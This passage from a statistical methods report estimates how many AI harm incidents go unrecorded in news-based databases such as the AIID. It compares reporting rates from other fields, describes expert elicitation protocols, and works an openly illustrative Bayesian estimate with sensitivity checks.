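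**Drug reactions.** Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a national monitoring programme. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and others, which compared such reports with the reactions that hospitals and general practices found by monitoring patients. The review estimated that about 94% of reactions went unreported, a reporting rate of about 6%. To report a reaction, a doctor has to notice it, suspect the drug and tell the programme. Suspecting the drug is much like recognising that AI played a part, so these studies are a closer match than most for the early steps of the AI chain.

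Severe reactions are not reliably reported at higher rates. Canada's programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. At a single Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions were reported. That rate is 18 times the Canadian one, probably in part because the Canadian figure covers a whole country, while the Australian one comes from a centre whose staff were interested enough in the problem to study it. Another Australian figure, for 80 patients with anaphylaxis, was 47.5%.

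**Hospital harm.** Inspectors at the US health department identified 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the inspectors then surveyed hospitals and got answers from 154 of them about 266 of the events. The hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49% of these events, and for another 16% the answer was unclear. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

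The reasons incidents go unreported matter as much as the reporting rate. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff often did not think of an unrecorded event as harm, or said that recording such events was not standard practice. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may likewise attribute the result to bad luck and not report it.

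The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that state or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events externally, but hospitals reported only five of the 15. Incidents in an AI company's internal log could likewise go unreported outside the company, so journalists might never hear of them.

**Consumer fraud.** *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used US Federal Trade Commission surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. It found that victims had complained to someone beyond their family and friends in about 45% of cases. Mengesha and colleagues quote a figure of 4.8% from the same research for complaints to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints).

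A survey can count only victims who know they were defrauded. Raval, in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, instead used four law-enforcement cases with data on both victims and complaints. In every case, there were several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. This differs from Anderson's result, perhaps partly because these cases included people who never noticed the fraud.

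Fraud allows a second direct comparison with the AIID. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AIID found 21 records of deepfake investment scams for the same year, or 0.5% as many. The people who complained had already noticed the fraud, suspected AI and told someone, so the 0.5% is a rough estimate of the share of cases that pass the remaining steps, from publication to the editor's decision.

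If only 4.8% of victims complain, the rate for the whole chain would be about 0.02% (0.5% × 4.8%). This is probably too low. The surveys covered mass-market fraud of all kinds, while the FBI complaints average about $144,000 in losses, and people who lose that much are presumably more likely to complain. The estimate could also be too high, because some of the 21 records are composites and many victims of deepfakes never suspect AI. A panel should see the calculation alongside these objections.

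**Violent crime.** The US government's annual National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) asks people about crimes against them, including crimes the police never heard about. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) describes it as a self-report survey and gives rates for people aged 12 or older. According to the Bureau's *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, victims or others reported almost half of violent crimes to the police. The share was 73% for robbery, 69% for aggravated assault, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. These victims generally know what happened to them, so the figures mostly measure whether someone decided to report the crime.

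Reporting rates can be high under favourable conditions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten separate systems supplement the main source of these reports. But in a European Commission poll that the paper also cites, consumers who reported a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency only 10% of the time. A user harmed by a chatbot may similarly complain to the company that runs it, where database editors will not see the complaint.

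The table grades this evidence for use with a news-based database such as the AIID.

| Evidence | Rate | Steps covered | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| California collisions against the AIID | 5–9% (ratio of totals) | All | Well for driverless cars, poorly for harms that nobody sees |
| FBI complaints against the AIID | 0.5% (ratio of totals) | Publication, submission, editing | Well for deepfake fraud, fairly well for other scams |
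| Drug reactions | About 6%, but 4–72% for severe ones | Noticing, finding the cause, telling | Fairly well for harms with an uncertain cause |
| Hospital harm | 35–51% | Noticing, internal recording | Fairly well for harms that only a company's staff could know about |
| Consumer fraud surveys | 4.8% to official bodies, 45% to any outsider | Telling | Fairly well for scams |
| Violent crime | 24–73% | Telling | Poorly for the level, better for differences between harms |
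| Aircraft and wildlife | 91% | Noticing, telling | Poorly, because trained staff report through established systems |

The table's rates from other fields work better as rough ceilings. Averaging the rates in the table would make no sense, because none of those from other fields includes publication in the press. If only 5% of a scam's victims tell an official body, a news-based database is unlikely to hold more than 5% of the cases. The share could still be higher, because journalists can learn of cases from a leak or a lawsuit that no victim started.

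### Why some harms are easier to find

The panel will have to give different rates for different kinds of harm, so the file also needs evidence on what makes rates vary.

More serious incidents are usually more likely to be reported. The reporting rate is 40% for simple assault and 69% for aggravated assault, a gap of 1.2 on the log-odds scale. The effect is probably larger for AI incidents, because when the harm is serious, victims are more likely to speak up and journalists are more likely to be interested. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Newspapers would cover a larger share of the serious cases than of the harmless ones.

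How quickly a harm develops affects its reporting rate, separately from how severe it is. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, points out that dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems rarely produce an event on a particular day. Such harms can be serious and still have a reporting rate close to zero.

The wish for privacy can keep victims from reporting even severe harms. Rape is among the gravest crimes in the victimisation survey, yet it has the lowest reporting rate, 2.1 below robbery on the log-odds scale. The same reluctance probably reduces reporting of sexual deepfakes and of the self-harm conversations discussed earlier. Some victims are also unable to speak publicly for themselves. In all 1,331 incidents involving children, the information came from a journalist, a party to a lawsuit, a regulator or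 a platform, and never from a child's own account.

Fear discourages employees as well as victims from reporting incidents. Wei and Heim write that potential reporters often hold back because they expect reprisals, and that this fear persists even in anonymous systems. A database will therefore miss many incidents that only insiders could reveal, unless someone leaks them.

The direction of the language and country bias is fairly clear, but its size is not. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that all three main databases rely mostly on English-language sources, but it did not record where incidents happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of failures by AI agents, collected its material with English-language searches and treats language bias as plausible but unmeasured. According to Mengesha and colleagues, however, some AIID contributors use machine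 translation to look for foreign cases. Without a measured ratio between English and other languages, the file should list the ratio as unknown and let the panel give a wide range.

Reporting rates also differ between companies. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. They linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Some of this must reflect how many people use ChatGPT, but stories about famous companies are also more likely to be published. A company can also appear to become more dangerous when it starts publishing its failures. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, one independent research site supplied the largest block of sources, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes were more visible.

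Finally, the people who complain are not representative of the people harmed. Raval contrasts the pattern of complaints with earlier research that found much higher fraud rates among Black and Hispanic Americans than in the general population. But he also found that areas with more victims had higher complaint rates, so complaints can give some indication of where harm is concentrated, even when almost all of it goes unreported.

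### Two opposite drifts over time

A reporting rate measured in one year may not hold in the next, because growing media attention raises it and fading novelty lowers it.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe both effects in the AIID. They suspect that fading novelty is much the stronger of the two. Between 2023 and 2025, AIID incidents roughly doubled while business spending on access to the leading AI models grew 25-fold, so the number of incidents per dollar fell by 91%.

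If harm per dollar had stayed constant, the reporting rate would have fallen by 91% in two years. That assumption is extreme, because AI systems may have become more reliable and many AIID incidents involve consumers, whose use does not appear in business spending. Trout and colleagues take the decline in incidents relative to use as a sign that AI is becoming safer per use. But if they are right about fading novelty, part of that decline comes from harms going unreported.

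The number of reports about a drug depends partly on how new the drug is, a pattern known in drug safety as the Weber effect. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a study of 20,854 German reports from 2000 to 2019, lists this effect alongside media attention, changes in the law and the severity of the reaction as influences on the number of reports. It concludes that nobody can separate their individual contributions. The same difficulty applies to AI, where new laws on incident reporting could also cause a sudden jump in reports.

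Reporting rates can also rise for a long time. In 2012, the same US health inspectors found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026). The capture rate rose from 14% in the 2012 report to between 35% and 51% in the 2025 report, which means it grew by an average of 7% to 10% a year. Press interest in AI can change much faster than hospital procedures.

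The balance between the two drifts probably depends on how new the type of harm is. A new type of incident gains attention at first and loses it once it becomes routine, so the panel should consider the drift separately for each type.

The AIID's records allow a partial check, because fading interest should reduce the number of articles per incident. In October 2025, the database held about 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents, or 4.4 per incident. The later copy that Mengesha and colleagues used held 6,787 reports of 1,405 incidents, or 4.8 per incident. The average did not fall, but it leaves out incidents that no longer get even one article.

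## Eliciting a prior for the mean reporting rate

The evidence file contains rates from about 0.02% to 91%, but none of them is β0, the average level of reporting that the model needs, so experts have to estimate it. In an elicitation, a facilitator asks experts structured questions about an unknown quantity and turns their answers into a probability distribution to use as the prior. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI incident database, so all the expert answers below are invented for illustration.

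Expert judgement is fairly weak evidence. Mengesha and colleagues rank it below direct measurement and below estimates built from partial sources. They advise giving no estimate if the experts cannot agree, or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, and reporting depends on the behaviour of victims, journalists and volunteers. But a reporting rate can be measured in theory though not in practice, and Colson and Cooke consider expert judgement well suited to quantities of that kind, such as the toxicity of a new substance to humans.

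### Which rate to ask about

No expert has ever come across the average stratum that β0 describes. Its reporting rate is the median across strata, because random deviations are as likely to be positive as negative. Experts can easily confuse this with two other averages. In the earlier example of chatbot harms, the database recorded 60% of severe cases and 0.1% of minor ones, and the three summaries of those two rates are far apart:

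| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the average log-odds (β0) | Average of 0.41 and −6.91 is −3.25 | 3.7% |
| Simple average of the rates | (60% + 0.1%) / 2 | 30% |
| Overall share reported | 100 records / 10,150 incidents | 1.0% |

The rate at β0 still differs from the simple average when strata are more alike. Suppose β0 corresponds to 5% and strata vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. A stratum one standard deviation above β0 has a rate of 12.5%, and a stratum one standard deviation below has a rate of 1.9%. The high rates pull the average up to about 7.3%. If an expert instead believes that the average rate across strata is 5%, then with the same spread β0 is about −3.37, which corresponds to a rate of 3.3%.

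The overall share weights each stratum by its number of incidents, so it also depends on whether common harms are less likely to be reported. If log λ and the log-odds of π are jointly normal across strata with covariance c, weighting by λ has the same effect as adding c to β0 before averaging. For example, if log λ has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.5 with the log-odds of reporting, so that c = −1, the overall share is 3.0%, compared with 7.3% if the two were uncorrelated. Anyone who estimates the share of all AI incidents that get recorded is therefore also judging which harms are common, which belongs in the model for λ.

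Experts are on firmer ground with a concrete stratum. The facilitator could ask: "Out of every 1,000 US residents who lost money to a cloned voice in 2025, how many have an individual record in the AIID snapshot of 1 December 2026?" The analyst then converts the answers for several strata into β0:

1. Turn each answer into log-odds.
2. Subtract the effect of any covariate that is above or below its average. If press attention to a harm is one standard deviation above average and β1 is 0.63, an answer of 10% becomes −2.20 − 0.63 = −2.83, or 5.6%.
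3. Average the results.

Suppose an expert's adjusted answers for five kinds of harm are 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The average log-odds are −3.0, which corresponds to a rate of 4.7%, lower than the simple average of 7.6%. The facilitator can describe 4.7% as the rate for a kind of harm in the middle, with half the kinds reported more often and half less, and ask the expert how far off it could be. The standard deviation of the five log-odds, about 1.3, is also a first guess at the size of the random effects.

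The five harms should come from the whole list of strata, including the obscure ones, because choosing famous harms would push β0 up. If the model gives visible and hidden harms separate averages, the panel has to do this once for each group.

### Delphi, Cooke's method and SHELF

O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes three protocols that the European Food Safety Authority recommends for panels. They differ mainly in how they combine several people's answers into one distribution.

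Delphi is the oldest of these methods. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. The experts stay anonymous to one another. The version Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) explained in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* used four questionnaires, and anyone whose answer lay outside the middle half of the group's answers had to defend or reconsider it. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers usually converged, mostly between the first and second rounds, and became more accurate where he could check them.

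In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Requiring only outliers to justify their estimates is especially worrying for hidden harms. The group may talk a fraud investigator out of a very low rate when she is the only member who has met the victims. Later versions ask for distributions instead of single estimates, but remote questionnaires also have practical problems. O'Hagan writes that when the food safety authority first tried one, the answers showed that experts had not read the instructions or had not fully understood them.

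Cooke's method weights experts by their performance. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the unknown quantity and for a set of seed questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. The true answer should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile one time in ten. An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly on the seed questions. Colson and Cooke calculate that this is 7% for an expert whose ranges miss three answers out of ten, and 0.2% for one whose ranges miss five. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second one that is higher for narrower ranges, but experts below an accuracy cutoff get no weight. Narrow ranges cannot make up for poor accuracy, because accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude and narrowness scores only by a factor of about three.

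Experts' accuracy is worth checking, because in 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts answer privately, see one another's answers, and discuss the differences. They then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Experts can keep their own opinions, which may be why O'Hagan's panels have never failed to agree on a distribution. However, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, caution that consensus methods can make the final distribution artificially narrow.

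*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compares SHELF and Cooke's method using the same three specialists. They answered ten questions about motor neurone disease, first alone and then together under SHELF. On a score that rewards putting high probability on the true answer (lower is better), SHELF scored 34.9, Cooke's method 36.3, a plain average of the three distributions 37.3, and the best individual 40.2. Cooke's method gave the most accurate medians. Three people are too few to show which method is better, and SHELF had an advantage because the experts were answering for the second time.

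### Why seed questions are scarce

The ideal seed question would ask for the known reporting rate of some AI incident database, but nobody has measured one. The substitutes all have drawbacks:

- **Reporting rates from other fields.** The panel has just read them in the evidence file. The analyst could hold a few back, but would then deprive the panel of evidence.
- **Facts about the database.** An analyst with old snapshots could ask how many incidents from March 2024 were on file by that September. Regular contributors would do well on this without knowing anything about harms that never reach the press.
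- **Predictions.** Experts could forecast how many deepfake frauds the AIID will add over the next three months. The answers arrive quickly, but they too concern recorded cases only.

A short list of seed questions can also produce misleading weights. In the study by Williams and colleagues, four of the ten questions asked for a number of people per 100,000 and the rest for a percentage. One expert's answers to those four were far from the other experts', perhaps because of the unfamiliar scale, and Cooke's method gave that expert a weight of zero. Without those questions, the expert would have had the highest weight of the three, at 0.45. Bolger and Rowe, cited in the study, calculated that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in how well calibrated two experts are.

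For AI reporting rates, a few seed questions are still worth asking to test whether the panel's ranges are too narrow, but they are a poor basis for weighting the experts.

### Running the panel

SHELF suits this problem best because different experts hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. A fraud investigator knows how few victims complain, an AIID editor knows which stories never reach the database, and neither can judge the overall reporting rate without hearing from the other. If the experts cannot meet, even by video, a Delphi process in which each expert gives a full probability distribution is next best. The steps below adapt O'Hagan's account of SHELF to AI incidents.

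1. Recruit four to eight people from different fields. A good panel might include an AIID editor, a journalist who covers AI, a fraud investigator, a specialist in drug-safety reports, someone who has handled complaints at an AI company, and a survey statistician. Leave out anyone who would naturally defer to another member. Write down each person's interests, since an AI company's employee may prefer a high reporting rate, which implies fewer hidden harms.
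2. Agree on the exact wording of the question. If one expert counts victims who appear only in a statistic and another does not, they will disagree for no good reason.
3. Send out the evidence file, ask for additions, and go through it together on the day. Then practise on an unrelated quantity.
4. Have each expert privately write down the lowest and highest plausible rate. The facilitator challenges these limits by asking the expert to imagine that a study has found a rate just outside them. An expert who would believe the study should widen the range.
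5. Ask for the median, and then for the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.
6. Show all the answers without names. Ask people to explain the differences by pointing to evidence, and bring in the quieter members.
7. Ask the group what probability an impartial observer would give to a few specific statements, such as that the rate is below 2.5%, below 4% or above 10%. A group that had to agree on a median at this point would probably just haggle over its members' earlier medians.
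8. Fit a curve, show the panel what it implies, and let them revise their answers.
9. Publish the question, the evidence, the anonymous individual answers, the main arguments and the final distribution, with the reason for each revision.

Several of these steps guard against known biases. The facilitator should never suggest a number before step 7, because opening with a question like "would you say about 5%?" would probably influence the result. O'Hagan asked people on his courses how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and how likely that they had more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both.

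Asking for quartiles also avoids the problem that people struggle to tell one extreme limit from another. In another of O'Hagan's exercises, people's first upper limit for the length of a taxi journey averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. This is a reason against asking for 5th and 95th percentiles, as Cooke does.

In SHELF, experts can also place counters in bins to show where they think the value lies. This works badly for low rates. With ten equal bins from 0% to 100%, rates of 0.1% and 9% share a bin, although a rate of 0.1% implies 90 times as many incidents. People also tend to spread their counters too evenly, so they would place some in the bins above 50%. An analyst who uses counters should at least keep the ratio between each bin's upper and lower limits the same, as in 1% to 2% and 2% to 4%.

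Some experts find percentages easier to think in and others prefer cases per thousand, so the facilitator should show every answer in both forms. The number of true incidents per record is also useful in step 8. If the panel settled on 5% for deepfake investment scams, each record would represent 20 scams, and the 21 AIID records from 2025 would imply about 420. That is less than a tenth of the FBI complaints in the evidence file, so the panel would have to lower the rate or explain why most of the complaints do not count.

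### One estimate or a chain of steps

An expert can estimate the reporting rate directly, or estimate the probability of passing each of the six steps from harm to record and multiply the six probabilities. The second method lets experts concentrate on the steps they know, and it makes better use of the evidence file, where most rates cover only one or two steps. O'Hagan calls this kind of breakdown "elaboration". He forecast the number of people in Britain aged 85 and over with a long-term illness in 2035 by multiplying the current illness rate, the future change in that rate and the future population. Good data existed for the current rate and the population, so his panel had to judge only the change.

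Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one applies to the cases that passed all the earlier steps. Suppose half of all cases are conspicuous and have a 90% chance of passing each of six steps, while the other half are obscure and have a 10% chance. Across all cases, the average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The true rate is 27%, because nearly all the cases that pass the first few steps are conspicuous. The facilitator should therefore ask, for instance, "Of the victims who told someone and suspected AI, how many appear in a published story?"

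Even with the right conditional probabilities, the range for the product can be much too narrow. An expert who overestimates how often victims recognise AI will probably also overestimate how often journalists write about it, since both errors come from remembering publicised cases. If the six estimates have the same standard deviation s on the log scale and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

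standard deviation of log π = s × √[6 × (1 + 5ρ)]

For example, if the median for each step is 61%, the median for the product is 5%. With s = 0.25, the 90% range for a single step is about 40% to 92%.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of log π | 90% range for π |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1.8% to 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.1% to 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.8% to 33% |

An analyst who assumed independence would publish a range whose top is 7.5 times its bottom. If the correlation were actually a moderate 0.5, the top should be 43 times the bottom. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the six separate answers.

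The panel therefore also has to estimate the correlation. SHELF has a fairly natural question for this: how likely is it that the true values for two steps are both above your medians, or both below? If the errors are independent, the answer is 50%. If they are jointly normal, an answer of 58% implies a correlation of about 0.25, and 67% implies 0.5.

Six steps make 15 pairs, and the answers can contradict one another. O'Hagan considers such methods unreliable for more than four or five quantities. It is more practical to merge the six steps into three:

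- Someone notices the harm, suspects AI and tells an outsider.
- A journalist or another source publishes the case in enough detail to identify it.
- The database receives the case and accepts it.

The panel can use both approaches, with half the members estimating the rate directly first and the other half starting with the chain, so that they don't all anchor on the same number. If the medians from the two approaches differ by more than a factor of two or three, the panel should look for the step that explains the gap. The final prior should be at least as wide as the distribution the chain gives when correlations between its steps are included, unless the panel can say what extra knowledge justifies a narrower one.

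### Turning the answers into a curve

Suppose the panel's impartial observer has a median of 5% for the mean reporting rate and a 90% range of 1% to 20%. These illustrative answers convert into a normal prior for β0 as follows:

1. The median gives the mean: ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94.
2. The limits are ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 and ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39.
3. In a normal distribution, each limit of a 90% range is 1.645 standard deviations from the mean. The lower limit gives a standard deviation of 1.65/1.645 = 1.00, and the upper limit gives 1.56/1.645 = 0.95.

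A standard deviation of 1 fits both limits well, so the prior is Normal(−2.94, 1). Its 90% range is 1.0% to 21%, and its quartiles are 2.6% and 9.4%. A SHELF panel with the same beliefs would give the quartiles instead of the outer limits. When the two limits imply very different standard deviations, such as 0.5 and 1.5, the analyst needs a skewed curve or has to ask the panel to reconsider.

Many analysts would first try a beta distribution, the standard choice for a proportion. Like the normal, it has two parameters, but here it behaves differently near zero. The lower tail matters a great deal because the true count depends on 1/π, the number of incidents per record.

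| | Normal on the log-odds scale | Beta(1, 13.5) | Beta(1.5, 17.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of π | 1.0% | 0.38% | 1.0% |
| Median | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 95th percentile | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that π is below 0.5% | 0.9% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Average of 1/π | 32 | Infinite | 36 |

Beta(1, 13.5) matches the panel's median and upper limit almost exactly, but its 5th percentile is 0.38%, where each record stands for about 260 incidents instead of the 100 implied by the panel's lower limit. This mismatch would be hard to see on an ordinary graph. The average of 1/π is also infinite, because the density does not fall towards zero as π does. Beta(1.5, 17.3) matches both limits but raises the median. It makes the average of 1/π finite, but the variance is still infinite.

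The analyst should choose the curve that better matches the experts' judgment about very low rates, so the facilitator should ask them how likely it is that the rate is below 0.5%. If they say 1%, the normal curve is right. If they say 6%, the analyst needs a longer lower tail, such as a wider normal or a Student-t distribution on the log-odds scale. The normal is also convenient because β0 already enters the model on that scale.

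### How wide the prior should be

The tuberculosis study had much better evidence for its prior than an AI panel will have. The World Health Organization estimated Brazil's detection rates from inventory studies, which match patient records from separate sources to find unreported cases. The estimates were 91% for 2012 (95% interval 78% to 100%), 84% for 2013 (73% to 99%) and 87% for 2014 (75% to 100%).

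Stoner and colleagues approximated each of the three estimates by a normal distribution on the log-odds scale and drew random values from each. They sorted the draws so that high values for one year were paired with high values for the others, then averaged them. This assumes that the three errors move together, which makes the average as uncertain as possible. With independent errors, the standard deviation would have been about 40% smaller. The result was roughly Normal(2, 0.4²) on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a reporting rate centred on 88%, with a 95% range of 77% to 94%.

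They then raised the standard deviation to 0.6, which widened the range to 70–96%. In their simulations with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% intervals missed the true counts too often once the prior was wrong by more than about 0.5 on the log-odds scale. They had also only approximated the World Health Organization's uncertainty.

An error of 0.5 is the difference between a reporting rate of 5% and one of 8%. No panel could promise that accuracy for AI incidents, for which no comparable inventory study seems to exist. The standard deviation of 1 in the illustrative prior is therefore a minimum, and a cautious choice would be larger.

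Experts are usually overconfident, which is a reason to widen the prior further. O'Hagan mentions studies in which people's 95% intervals contained the truth as little as 65% of the time. If the errors were normal, those intervals were only about half as wide as they should have been. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 would stretch the 90% range to between 0.2% and 59%, a factor of about 300, which is wide enough that Mengesha and colleagues would give no estimate. But O'Hagan also thinks these studies may exaggerate the problem, because researchers tend to pick questions with surprising answers. Starting with the plausible range and using quartiles should also reduce overconfidence.

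The analyst can reasonably carry a second prior, with a standard deviation of 1.5, through the analysis. Its 90% range is 0.4% to 38%, which spans slightly less than the factor of 100. If the answers to more than a few of the seed questions fall outside the ranges the panel gave, the analyst should make this the main prior.

### When experts still disagree

Some disagreements disappear once experts find that they were answering different questions, but others are about facts. One expert may think that most deepfake victims eventually learn what happened to them, and another that most never do. An hour of discussion won't resolve that disagreement, because nobody has the data.

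Suppose one expert's median for the reporting rate is 10% and another's is 1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. An analyst could combine the two curves in either of two standard ways. A linear pool averages their heights, and a logarithmic pool multiplies the curves together after raising each to the power of its weight. With equal weights, the results are:

| | Median or peaks | 90% range |
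|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 4.7% to 20% |
| Second expert | 1% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| Linear pool | Peaks near 1% and 10% | 0.5% to 17% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.2% | 1.5% to 7.1% |

The logarithmic pool is as narrow as either expert's curve, but its 90% range excludes both of their medians. The experts disagree sharply, yet this pool gives a confident estimate of a rate that neither of them believes. The linear pool still shows the disagreement, since its height at 3.2% is only about a ninth of its height at the peaks.

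A distribution with two peaks can look absurd as one person's opinion. In the motor neurone study, the linear pool gave a high probability that a new test would detect either about 80% or nearly 100% of one group of cases, but a low probability that it would detect 90%. Williams and colleagues could see no plausible reason for this. O'Hagan objects more generally that a pooled distribution represents nobody's beliefs. These objections matter less for the reporting rate than they seem to, since two peaks can accurately summarize two rival accounts of how incidents get recorded.

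Soares and colleagues think consensus methods may suit topics with little evidence, but are less suitable for studies meant to guide further research, where readers need to see the full range of views. Estimating AI incidents fits both descriptions. The analyst should use SHELF to bring the experts as close to agreement as possible, then check whether their individual medians still differ by more than the agreed range allows. If so, the analyst should run the model once with each rival prior and publish the results side by side, with a sentence on what each expert believes. The linear pool can serve as a single summary for readers who need one, but the logarithmic pool should not.

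To apply the linear pool, the analyst can mix posterior draws from the separate runs. In principle, each run's share should be proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the recorded counts under that prior. When the analyst knows little about λ, the counts barely distinguish the two priors, so the shares stay close to the prior weights. Giving more weight to the expert whose total seems more believable would amount to adding a second, undeclared prior.

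## Computing the estimate and testing its sensitivity

An analyst who has a recorded count and a prior for β0 can calculate a total. This example uses the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI reports for the AIID in 2025 and the invented panel's prior, Normal(−2.94, 1), which centres on a reporting rate of 5%. The result illustrates the method and is not an estimate of AI harm in 2025. Nobody has cleaned the records by the rules described earlier, and the example applies one reporting rate to every kind of harm.

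### From 362 records to a total

If the analyst knew that the reporting rate was exactly 5%, the total would be 362/0.05 = 7,240, give or take about 10% for chance. When the rate is uncertain, the analyst can simulate the total in four steps:

1. Draw β0 from Normal(−2.94, 1) and convert it to a reporting rate, π.
2. Draw the expected number of records, m = πλ, from a gamma distribution with shape 362 and rate 1. This is the posterior for m when the prior on λ is proportional to 1/λ.
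3. Divide m by π to get the incident rate, λ.
4. Draw the unrecorded count from Poisson((1 − π)λ) and add the 362 recorded incidents.

Suppose one draw gives β0 = −3.5, so π is 2.9%, and m = 350. Then λ is about 11,900, and the expected number of unrecorded incidents is about 11,600. If the Poisson draw is 11,650, the total for this draw is 12,012.

After many thousands of draws, the median total is about 7,200, the mean is 11,700, and the 90% credible interval runs from 1,700 to 36,000. Almost all of this width comes from the prior, and chance variation in the 362 records contributes less than 1% of the variance on the log scale. The interval's limits are 362 divided by 21% and by 1%, the ends of the panel's 90% range for π.

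The median is the better number to publish. The mean is higher because a few draws with very low reporting rates produce very large totals, so the mean depends on the part of the prior that the experts are least able to judge. If the prior's standard deviation were 1.5, the median would stay at 7,200 but the mean would rise to about 21,500.

Steps 1 and 2 do not depend on each other, so the analyst can try a different prior for π without refitting anything. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) recommends this arrangement for models that the data only partly determine. The analyst models the identified part flexibly, puts an informative prior on the rest, and then varies that prior. The paper also warns analysts to check what the two priors jointly imply for the original quantities, which here include λ.

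### Changing one choice at a time

The first row of the table treats the rate as known. Each row below the base case changes one thing about it.

| Choice | Median total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate known to be 5% | 7,240 | 6,600 to 7,900 |
| **Base case:** prior centred on 5%, standard deviation 1, prior on λ proportional to 1/λ | 7,200 | 1,700 to 36,000 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 7,200 | 3,400 to 16,000 |
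| Standard deviation 1.5 | 7,200 | 940 to 81,000 |
| Prior centred on 1% | 36,000 | 7,300 to 186,000 |
| Prior centred on 20% | 1,800 | 640 to 7,900 |
| Beta(1, 13.5) prior for π | 7,200 | 1,800 to 95,000 |
| Flat prior on λ | 18,500 | 3,700 to 95,000 |
| Prior on λ proportional to 1/λ² | 3,200 | 1,000 to 14,000 |
| 10% of records are false | 6,500 | 1,500 to 32,000 |
| Reports cluster | 7,200 | 1,500 to 42,000 |
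| Harms cluster | 7,200 | 1,700 to 36,000 |
| Reporting rates differ between kinds of harm | 11,700 | 2,500 to 59,000 |

The estimate depends most on the centre of the prior. Moving it from 20% to 1% multiplies the median by 20, and neither value is unreasonable given the evidence file. Ecologists have the same difficulty. When Royle applied two estimators to counts of six bird species, the estimated numbers of birds changed substantially with the prior on the detection rate.

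In a full model with a proper prior on λ, the analyst should adjust that prior and the prior on the reporting rate together. When Bradshaw and Blei tested lower reporting rates, they raised the prior for the number of assaults to match each cut. Otherwise the two priors would have predicted too few reports, and the model would have compensated by raising the reporting rate again. The estimated totals changed with the priors, but the effects of most covariates barely changed. The covariate effects on reporting began to shrink towards zero only under the largest cuts.

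The last row corrects the base case's simplification that all kinds of harm are reported at the same rate. Suppose the 362 records are spread evenly over many kinds of harm, whose reporting rates vary around β0 with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. A record stands for about 52 incidents if its kind of harm is one standard deviation below average, and about 8 if it is one standard deviation above. The average of those two is 30, while a record at β0 stands for only 20. Applying the typical rate to the whole database therefore gives too low a total, which is another reason to estimate each stratum separately and then add the results.

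### The prior on the incident rate

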